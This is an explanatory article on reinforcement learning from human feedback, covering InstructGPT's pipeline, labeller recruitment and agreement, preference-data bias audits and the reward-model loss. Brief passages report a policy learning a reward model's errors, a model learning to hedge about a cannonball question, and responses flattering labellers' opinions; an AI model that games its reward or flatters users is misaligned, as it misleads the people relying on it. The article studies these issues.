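# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: training the reward model, the data it needs, and why the first run takes weeks

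## What RLHF is and the three stages of the standard pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to give responses that people prefer. People read two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which response a person would pick. The language model then generates responses to new requests, and training makes it more likely to produce responses the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia have since used it for their own models.

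RLHF starts from a base model, a language model whose only training so far has been to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Such a model continues whatever text it receives, called the prompt, and its continuation is called the response. When the prompt is a question, an answer is one plausible continuation, but so is a second question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives an example in which the prompt contained a short Python function and asked what a list named C was for. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), produced four lettered options, A to D, like those in a multiple-choice quiz. InstructGPT answered that the list stores values of the binomial coefficient while the function runs,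 which is not quite right. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate the difference, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the question about half the time. The base model was therefore often able to answer, but a user could not rely on it to do so.

Much stronger base models also do this. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Post-training means all the training that comes after the base model exists, including RLHF.

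### Why people compare responses

The obvious remedy is to write good responses and train the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of the standard pipeline. But imitation has limits. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and pointed out that the imitation objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong one of two synonyms. It also pushes the model to reproduce the poor examples in the data along with the good ones.

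Reinforcement learning works from a score instead. The model receives a number, the reward, for each output, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. This suits games with points, but most of what people want from a language model has no ready-made score, and writing a formula for one is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to express success as a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well without doing what people want. The quality of a summary is also hard to capture in a formula. Researchers had long used ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary, but Stiennon and colleagues found that people judged summaries better when the model was optimised against a reward model than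 when it was optimised for ROUGE.

People can often recognise a good result without being able to produce or define it. For example, almost anyone can say which of two clips looks more like a backflip, even if they couldn't steer a many-jointed simulated robot through one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports that people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks. The basic unit of data in RLHF is therefore the comparison, in which a person, called a labeller, judges that response A to a prompt is better than response B.

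Reinforcement learning needs far more outputs than labellers can judge. Each of the main training runs by Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million responses, while labellers supplied at most about 60,000 judgements. A reward model trained on those judgements takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, so a limited number of human comparisons can guide millions of training steps.

The claim that judging is easier than writing needs some qualification. In the same experiments, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles, even though the model's summaries consisted mostly of sentences copied whole from the source. The instructions had not told labellers to penalise copying, and the researchers suspected that some labellers were looking for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy.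 Comparisons train a model towards whatever labellers reward in the time they have, which may not be what the developers intended.

### The three stages as InstructGPT ran them

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test. The prompts came mainly from customers who were trying out earlier InstructGPT models in OpenAI's Playground, a web interface, and had been told that OpenAI might train on their data. Training then had three stages.

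The SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts. For each, a labeller wrote the response the model should give, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate it. The resulting SFT model answers instructions, whereas GPT-3 might just continue the text. Both later stages build on the SFT model.

The reward-model stage used about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, labellers ranked between four and nine responses, most of them from SFT models. Ranking collects comparisons faster, since an ordering of four responses contains 6 comparisons and an ordering of nine contains 36. The dataset therefore had far more comparisons than prompts. The reward model began as an SFT model, with the final layer that predicts tokens replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusted the model so that the difference between two responses' scores predicted which one the labeller had ranked higher.

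The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and no human labels. In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses an action in a given situation. Here the policy is the language model being trained, the situation is a prompt, and the action is a whole response. The policy starts as the SFT model. It generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring responses more likely. A KL penalty reduces the reward as the policy drifts away from the SFT model. Because this stage adds no new human judgement, the policy can learn the reward model's errors.

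The researchers tested the result on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to encourage it to follow instructions. Some of that gain came from SFT. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model about 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what the comparisons added.

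The result for the small model shows which outputs people preferred on the mix of requests that OpenAI's customers happened to send, nearly half of them for open-ended writing. It does not mean that the small model had caught up with GPT-3 in knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers questions truthfully, the main 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. A separate group of labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which seems to reduce the concern that the judges favoured it because their own choices had trained the reward model.

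OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of these models, describes the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining (the next-token training that produced GPT-3). The question about the list C fits that interpretation, since GPT-3 could already answer it in about half of its attempts.

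### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Many of the same people at OpenAI worked on the few projects that led from early RLHF to ChatGPT. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each judgement took three to five seconds, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviours such as the backflip. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They needed only 5,000 comparisons to make its prose more cheerful or more descriptive, but their summarisation models showed the copying described above. Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries in 2020 with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers, and got better results. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human-written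 references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated references. The models trained on comparisons also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage over imitation at 6.7 billion parameters. InstructGPT extended the procedure from one task to nearly anything a customer might type. ChatGPT followed later in 2022, and OpenAI (2022) described its training as the InstructGPT method with slight differences in data collection. The main difference was the use of dialogue. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they ranked alternative replies taken from conversations with the chatbot.

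### RLHF within post-training in 2026

For a while after ChatGPT, interest in post-training mostly meant interest in RLHF. By 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer process. Lambert divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the question-and-answer format and basic instruction following. Preference training, where RLHF is the dominant approach, shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer is correct or a test passes. Most of the new research is on this third kind.

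Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert helped develop, used about 1 million SFT examples, about 1 million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Its SFT set is about 75 times the size of InstructGPT's, which was practical because other language models wrote most of it. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, went through a large run of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems before any preference training, and preference reward models were used only in the final stage. It is uncertain how closely the training of the leading commercial models resembles either recipe, because their developers have not released full details.

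In 2023, people still disagreed about whether RLHF was necessary, and many companies held that SFT was enough. Lambert argues that later work has repeatedly shown otherwise, and that RLHF carries over to new domains far better than SFT does. He is not a neutral judge, having spent years building such models, but the InstructGPT and summarisation results both support his view. Verifiable rewards do not obviously remove the need for RLHF either, because a program can check a sum but has no right answer to compare against when somebody writes that they are panicking about tomorrow's presentation.

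### Set-up time and round time

"How long does RLHF take?" has two quite different answers, depending on whether the pipeline already exists.

Set-up time covers the work that a team does once. The team has to find and screen labellers, write their instructions and train them on the task. It also has to gather prompts, which can be difficult when there is no product yet. Labellers had to make up prompts for the very first InstructGPT models because people seldom sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3. The team also needs written responses for SFT, and software that can train a reward model and then run it alongside the policy.

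Round time is how long one more pass takes once the pipeline is in place. The team samples responses from the current policy, sends them to labellers, retrains the reward model on the enlarged set of comparisons, trains the policy against it and checks the result. Ouyang and colleagues note that the reward-model and PPO stages can be repeated indefinitely, though most of their comparisons used responses from SFT models. OpenAI reports several iterations for ChatGPT, and Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2.

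Working in separate rounds was a deliberate choice. In the 2017 system, comparison, reward-model training and policy training all ran at once. Ziegler and colleagues tried something similar with text and regretted it, because a bug in any one part broke the whole run, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, that person's judgements might already have gone into the reward model. They recommended collecting comparisons in batches and holding the reward model fixed while the policy trains. Stiennon and colleagues then worked in batches. Each batch can take longer to come back, but a team has time to check it and can fix one component without restarting the others.

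As a rough formula, if set-up takes time S and each round takes time R, the first RLHF model arrives after S + R and the n-th after S + nR. When a team with a running pipeline promises a new version soon, it is counting only R. A team that starts with only a base model also needs S, and more computing power can't eliminate that time because people still have to screen labellers and decide what their instructions should say. A team that changes what counts as a good response, or extends the model to a field the labellers don't know, has to repeat part of the set-up, so its next round takes longer than the one before.

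## Collecting human comparisons: prompts, instructions and labellers

Before labelling starts, a team has to choose prompts, sample responses, write instructions, and recruit and screen labellers. It then runs a small calibration batch, collects the labels and audits them. In practice the steps overlap. Ouyang and colleagues kept changing the InstructGPT instructions during the project, partly because some were confusing and partly because the researchers only gradually worked out what they wanted to measure.

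### Choosing prompts

A reward model learns from the prompts labellers see, so these should resemble what people will ask the finished model. OpenAI had some evidence for this from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, and both versions did slightly worse on customers' prompts than its ordinary SFT model. Public collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. These two made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

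When a product already exists, its users' prompts are the obvious choice, but they need cleaning. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates by checking for prompts that shared a long opening, took at most 200 prompts from any one customer, and filtered out personal information. Users supplied most of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, and labellers wrote the other 6,600 or so. The labellers' prompts were arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, or tasks based on the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.

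A model can respond badly to kinds of prompts that are rare in its training data. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several theories about the benefits. The researchers suspected that its training data contained too few prompts with a false premise.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had labellers chat with a model about any text-based task they chose and pick between two replies at each turn. This way, labellers mostly judge answers to questions they understand and care about, but a few dozen paid workers may not ask the questions a million users would.

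### Sampling responses, and one turn against several

A comparison is informative only if a person can see a difference between the responses. Two samples from one model may be nearly the same, so many teams compare responses from different models. But the responses need to be close in quality to those of the model in training, because the reward model will score that model's outputs. Bai and colleagues started with a model trained without RLHF, then used best-of-N sampling (generating several responses, usually 16, and keeping those an early reward model scored highest), and finally used RLHF models, which they updated roughly weekly. They expected comparisons to get harder as responses improved.

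The team also has to decide whether labellers judge replies to single requests or replies in the middle of a conversation. Single requests are simpler to distribute, and several people can label the same one. Conversations test whether a model still follows a constraint from three turns ago or handles a correction well, which matters if the product is a chatbot. In Anthropic's interface, the labeller's chosen reply became part of the conversation, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

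That design made conversations in the harmlessness data get steadily worse, because labellers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply. The data therefore contained plenty of bad behaviour but few examples of how to recover from it. Bai and colleagues believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other teams to have labellers choose the better reply instead.

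### Writing the instructions

Labellers need more instruction than "choose the better response" when the criteria conflict. A response can help with a request that the model should refuse, or it can be more useful than the alternative but contain an error. OpenAI's labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The excerpts in the InstructGPT paper come from the evaluation instructions, so they do not describe how labellers ranked the responses used to train the reward model. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* reports that the full document later disappeared from the web and that Lambert recovered a copy.

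Under the evaluation rules, labellers should usually rank the more truthful and harmless output higher. They should prefer the more helpful output only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes field such as medical or legal advice. If two outputs are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labellers should give the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt the end user, or mark a tie if that is unclear. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

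Ouyang and colleagues explain that they did not use these rules in training because doing so would have required difficult decisions about refusals. A model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests, and the acceptable level of risk differs between applications. They left the problem to later work, so InstructGPT followed most harmful instructions.

A sensible instruction can have unwanted effects. OpenAI told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the relevant factors. The researchers suspected that labellers had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

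At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues defined their terms more loosely, mostly letting labellers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking. They did say that lying isn't helpful, and their longer instructions included worked examples, such as a model quoting an exact air fare it cannot know. Labellers still often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, because they didn't have time to check every claim.

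Asking about each criterion separately can reduce conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that labellers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged them separately, but only 61.65% when they had to combine them into one preference. In a quality inspection of 10% of the data, approval fell from at least 90% to below 80% with the combined question. Separate questions require two judgements per pair, though, and the developers must decide during training how to weigh them against each other, instead of leaving that decision to each labeller.

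### Recruiting and screening labellers

OpenAI hired its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The screening had four parts:

- Candidates flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and responses, and researchers compared the flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt, and researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
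- Candidates wrote responses to sensitive prompts that needed some tact, which researchers rated from 1 to 7.
- Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The cut-offs were 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. These limits were soft, and the final choice was subjective. OpenAI could not legally hire based on demographics, so it used the fourth part to choose a team whose members could together cover many groups.

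This screening selects people who already agree with the researchers. A developer with a clear specification may want that, but it narrows whose preferences the model learns. In a voluntary survey of the labellers, which received 19 responses, most respondents were under 35 and came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

Anthropic screened workers by their writing. Bai and colleagues invited US workers with a "Master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them produced 80% of the early data. The researchers read those workers' conversations and kept the people who wrote varied and sophisticated ones, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. This was quick but did not test judgement directly. They also hired through Upwork, where paying by the hour made it easier to encourage careful work. Mechanical Turk workers, who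 were paid by the task, were faster and supplied about 80% of the data.

A small team of labellers is easier to talk to. OpenAI kept its group small for that reason and answered questions in a shared chat room, while Anthropic discussed difficult cases on Slack every day. However, a small team cannot cover many languages or specialist fields, and one prolific labeller with unusual tastes has more influence on the data.

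### The calibration batch

A calibration batch is a trial run with the real interface and instructions. In the usual method, which Bai and colleagues outline, researchers carefully label a small set of examples themselves. They mix these "golden" examples into every labeller's ordinary work and give some of the ordinary examples to several labellers. They then check how often each person matches the golden labels and the other labellers.

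If most labellers miss the same golden example, the cause is probably an unclear instruction or a wrong golden label rather than carelessness. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, even researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. It therefore makes sense to keep a golden example only if several researchers agree on its label after discussion.

A batch of 100 examples gives only a rough estimate of how often a labeller matches the golden labels. Someone whose long-run rate is 75% could score anywhere from about 66 to 84 by chance, so a strict cut-off at 75 would reject nearly half of such people. Soft cut-offs like OpenAI's are therefore reasonable.

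Anthropic couldn't get this method to work well with open-ended conversations. Its researchers had labellers review one another's choices, but those who discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores because their comparisons were harder. The models in the interface also kept changing. The researchers then tried judging labellers by their performance as reviewers, but the results matched poorly with their own spot-checks. A team that wants natural conversations can still include a fixed set of comparisons, though this takes some labelling time.

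### Labelling formats

A labeller can rate each response on its own, for example from 1 to 5, or compare responses directly. Ratings are convenient because they require only one response at a time, but people use scales differently, so one person's 4 may be another's 3 even when both prefer the same response. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, 468 online workers rated 900 responses, with about five ratings per response. Despite attention checks, the agreement coefficient between one worker and the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. The workers did not also compare those responses in pairs, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the rating format rather than the subject.

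Ratings can also contradict direct choices. Psychologists have long known that people sometimes choose A over B and then rate B higher, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Ratings can still be turned into comparisons. UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from GPT-4, pairs the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. But Lambert says almost everyone trains on direct comparisons and keeps ratings as extra information.

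Labellers usually also record how strongly they prefer one response. A five-point scale might run from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early eight-point scale had no midpoint, so labellers had to choose one response. The argument for allowing ties is that a forced choice between equal responses is little better than a coin toss, but a tie option can also give tired labellers an easy way to avoid reading closely.

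In practice the difference was smaller than it looks. The even scale made labellers choose one response, but Anthropic told them to use the buttons near the middle when the two were equally good. Bai and colleagues then discarded every comparison with the weakest preference and treated the rest as plain choices of equal weight.

A labeller can also rank more than two responses, as InstructGPT's labellers did. Ranking K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, because each response pairs with K−1 others and this counts every pair twice. InstructGPT's reward-model data had 33,000 prompts, a figure often mistaken for the number of comparisons. Four responses per prompt (6 pairs) would give about 200,000 pairs in total, and nine (36 pairs) would give about 1.2 million. OpenAI encouraged ties between similar responses, so the number of pairs with a clear winner was probably somewhat lower than the formula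 gives.

Pairs derived from a ranking are less useful than the same number of separate comparisons. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, the choice of A over C follows automatically. An ordering of nine responses produces 36 pairs but contains no more information than about 18.5 independent yes-or-no answers (log₂ 9!). It also covers only one prompt, so misreading that prompt can affect all 36 pairs. Ranking is still efficient because the labeller reads each response once and uses it in several comparisons. Comparing two responses at a time is better suited to conversations, where the labeller has to pick one reply to continue.

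### HelpSteer3: a recent protocol

Few organisations publish both their human preference data and how they collected it. Nvidia did so for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons on general questions, science and technology, code, and 13 languages other than English.

The prompts came from ShareGPT and WildChat-1M, two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers sampled the general and scientific prompts across topics and levels of difficulty. Seventeen models wrote the responses, two different models for each prompt. Many prompts were conversations, and the labeller judged only the final reply. To avoid using ChatGPT's output, the researchers replaced the earlier chatbot turns with text from models they had chosen. This could make a conversation slightly unnatural, but a check of around a hundred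 examples suggested that it rarely did.

More than 6,400 labellers from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI recruited the labellers for English and code, and a second vendor, Translated, recruited those for other languages. Labellers needed a relevant degree for scientific questions, work experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for the multilingual part. They could use a search engine to check facts but could not use a language model.

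The labeller first decided whether to skip each example, for instance because it contained personal information, asked for medical or financial advice, or required knowledge from after July 2024. The labeller then rated both responses from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and explained the helpfulness ratings in writing. Finally, the labeller chose between the responses on a six-point scale without a tie and justified the choice in one or two sentences. If both responses were too bad to be valid, the labeller could choose a separate option.

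The guidelines tie the labeller's choice between responses to the ratings, with overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity should matter only when everything else is equal. Labellers can choose "slightly better" only if the helpfulness ratings differ by at most one point, and "much better" only if they differ by at least two. The total effect of mistakes matters more than their number. In one example, the question is who won the 2024 European football championship. A response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that gets those details right but names England.

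Three to five labellers judged each example independently. Wang and colleagues removed an example if any labeller had marked both responses invalid. They kept the three judgements closest to each other and dropped the example if even these were more than two points apart. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded the result. Opposing slight preferences could therefore average to zero, and they left these ties out when training reward models.

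The published agreement is high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. But the researchers calculated it after removing the outlying judgements and the most disputed examples, so it measures how consistent the finished dataset is and is not comparable with a raw agreement rate from InstructGPT.

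Scale AI's labellers usually said one response was clearly better, while Translated's more often gave a slight preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two vendors may have trained their labellers differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses. A team that uses two vendors could check which explanation is right by giving both the same few hundred examples.

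### What agreement rates imply about noise

Screened labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. For Anthropic's data, Bai and colleagues reported average agreement of about 63%, which they called poor. With lower agreement, the second team would need more data to learn the same thing.

A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose every comparison has a correct answer and each labeller independently finds it with probability p. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A is

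A = p² + (1−p)².

Solving for p gives about 0.84 when A is 73% and about 0.75 when A is 63%. Labellers can therefore be fairly accurate even when their agreement rate seems modest, because two people who are each right 84% of the time will disagree about 27% of the time.

If a vote for the correct response counts as +1 and a vote for the other as −1, the average vote is 2p−1. With n votes, random variation in the average is roughly 1/√n, so the ratio of signal to noise is about (2p−1)√n. To keep that ratio the same when p falls, n has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/(2p−1)². In this model, (2p−1)² equals 2A−1, which is 0.46 for the first team and 0.26 for the second. The second team therefore needs about 1.8 times as many labels (0.46/0.26).

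This is a rule of thumb derived from a model of random errors, and nobody has measured it for these two reward models. Anthropic's 63% also measures agreement between its researchers and the crowdworkers, while OpenAI's 73% measures agreement among labellers. The calculation above assumes that Anthropic's researchers were exactly as accurate as the workers. If they were more accurate, the workers must have been noisier to produce the same 63%:

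| Assumed accuracy of Anthropic's researchers | Implied accuracy of its labellers | Labels needed, relative to InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the labellers | 75% | 1.8 times |
| 84%, as implied for InstructGPT's labellers | 69% | 3.1 times |
| 100% | 63% | 6.8 times |

The true ratio may also be lower than any of these. Anthropic's figure comes from only about 320 examples, which Bai and colleagues suspected were unusually difficult. The two projects' comparisons also differed, since OpenAI's labellers ranked up to nine responses, some of them presumably bad, while Anthropic's chose between two replies, often from similar models.

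The model also assumes that labellers make errors independently. If most labellers are impressed by the same confident mistake, the agreement rate rises while the data gets worse. A separate group of labellers, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group, but this probably doesn't mean that screening made people less accurate.

The value of p also varies between comparisons. Suppose half the comparisons are obvious and the other half are toss-ups. Labellers would agree on all the obvious ones and half the toss-ups, giving 75% agreement overall, which is close to InstructGPT's rate. But no labeller would be right 84% of the time on either kind of comparison, and more labels on the toss-ups would add no information.

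The same arithmetic applies to choosing between one labeller per comparison and several. With p = 0.75, a majority vote of three people is right about 84% of the time, as good as a single label from the more accurate team. But the signal in that one vote is about 0.47, while three labels on three different comparisons give 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Spreading the labels out is therefore better if errors are random and new prompts are easy to get. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled only once because of cost. A team still needs repeated labels on part of the data to measure agreement and find the comparisons that people dispute. Using three to five labels throughout, as Nvidia did, makes more sense when the aim is a clean public dataset.

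### When disagreement is not error

Two people can disagree about a joke, about how blunt medical advice should be, or about whether a political answer is fair without either being wrong, but the arithmetic assumes that at least one of them made a mistake. A reward model trained on pooled choices learns a compromise or the majority view. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that a group particularly affected by a response might deserve more weight than the average labeller.

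Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even this objection rests on a doubtful assumption, that every labeller has a preference. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Other labellers have a preference but understand the question differently. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third wants something they can act on.

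The remedy depends on which of these is happening. Answers with no opinion behind them deserve little or no weight. If labellers interpret "helpful" differently, they need better instructions. If people really hold different values, the developers have to decide whose preferences the model should follow, or train it to serve different groups differently. Collecting more labels from the same pool will not settle that.

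Ghafouri and colleagues found that labellers' inconsistency was not random in two datasets of human feedback on language models. Removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Results can therefore depend heavily on which labellers a team removes, although this does not prove that the remaining labellers were right. The problem is probably smaller for everyday comparisons. The researchers accept that people are likely to have stable preferences when one response is plainly better.

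To tell these cases apart, a team can show some labellers the same comparison again after a few weeks, with the responses in the opposite order or the question slightly reworded. Someone who keeps changing their answer probably has a weak preference or none. Repeating comparisons won't reveal different readings of the criteria, because a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently. Reading the labellers' written reasons or talking to them is more useful for that.

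### Auditing for length, formatting, opening words and flattery

Labellers sometimes prefer a response for features that don't make it better. These preferences matter more than random errors because they push many labels in the same direction, and training against the reward model can then amplify them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that human feedback leans towards whatever is easy to judge. For example, a labeller can see at a glance which answer is longer, but may need twenty minutes to check a legal claim.

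A labeller who cannot tell which of two explanations is correct may reasonably guess that the longer, more detailed one was written with more care. Under Nvidia's guidelines, labellers who consider two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. This counteracts a preference for padding, but it also creates a small preference for brevity, so it is suitable only if the developers want that.

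Formatting is harder to classify as a bias, because headings and lists often make a response easier to read. The same guidelines say that labellers should generally prefer more readable formatting. This preference becomes a bias when labellers reward a bulleted list whose points are wrong or would have worked better as two sentences.

A response's opening words set an expectation for the rest, so "Sure!" sounds helpful before any help has been given, and an apology sounds like failure. Bai and colleagues describe a test of their reward models, written by their researchers, in which someone asks how US presidential elections work. One response apologises, says that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other begins with "Sure!" and gives a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The researchers considered the honest response better, but the reward models scored the wrong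 one much higher. This is only suggestive evidence of what labellers had rewarded, because the responses differed in more than their openings and the models had never trained on human-written responses.

Labellers can favour responses that flatter their own opinions, because agreement is pleasant and a person who believes something false may mistake a correction for an error. The risk seems greatest when labellers write their own prompts, as they did for Anthropic, because any flattery is then aimed at the person judging the response. A labeller judging a response to someone else's question has less at stake, but may still share that person's view.

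A team can start by auditing the labels it has already collected, calculating how often the longer response, the one with more lists and the one on the left won. In Nvidia's data the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so labellers did not favour either position overall. Wang and colleagues also searched the labellers' written justifications for keywords. About 49% mentioned something related to correctness, and 31% mentioned length or detail. For code, the share mentioning length or detail rose to 38%, probably because the instructions had asked labellers to check for sufficient comments. People do not always know or admit why they chose a response, so these counts may miss some of their reasons.

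Simple counts cannot separate bias from quality, since longer responses may also contain more correct information. A better test changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. To test length, the team pads a response with repetition and asks labellers to compare it with the original. To test formatting, it presents the same sentences as a paragraph and as a list. To test opening words, it adds "Great question!" to the start of one of two identical responses. If labellers had no real preference, the split across 400 such pairs would nearly always fall between 45% and 55%, so a 62% preference for the padded version would be clear evidence of a bias.

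Flattery needs a different test, because it depends on what the user believes. The team writes a prompt in which the user states an opinion on a factual question, then a second version in which the user states the opposite opinion. Both versions come with the same two responses, one supporting each opinion. The facts don't change, so the same response should be better in both versions. A labeller whose choice follows the user's opinion is rewarding agreement.

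## Training and checking the reward model

A reward model is a language model with a different final layer. At each token, an ordinary language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and its final layer converts that list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, a team replaces this layer with one that converts the hidden state into a single number, the score. The score comes from the hidden state at the last token because these models process text from left to right. Each hidden state can reflect only the text up to that point, so only the last one can reflect the whole prompt and response.

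*CRISP* (2026), a project on judging whether responses are culturally appropriate, gives the calculation in one line:

r(x, y) = w · h + b

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the response, h is the hidden state at the last token, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The weights in w start at random values, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network. Nothing limits the score to a fixed range, so −3 and 15 are both possible. The CRISP recipe specifies the last *non-padding* token. Padding tokens are filler that teams add to shorter texts so that all the texts in a batch are the same length. A program that reads a padding token by mistake can return a score with little relation to the response.

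The rest of the network can come from a base model or from one that has already had some post-training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models with different starting points, data and settings, and scored them out of 100 on their benchmark. With the same data, a reward model that started from the base Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, and one that started from Meta's instruction-following version scored 72.8. The choice seems to have mattered less for InstructGPT in 2022. Its final reward model started from a GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, mostly for historical reasons, but Ouyang and colleagues report in an appendix that they got similar results from the ordinary GPT-3 and from the SFT model.

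### Deriving the loss

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model's predictions are bad and that training tries to reduce. For reward models it comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The model gives every response a score r and assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

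Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones.

The next step is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Write y_w for the response the labeller chose and y_l for the one the labeller rejected. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all comparisons. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Each comparison therefore contributes

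loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, notes that this is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences between scores.

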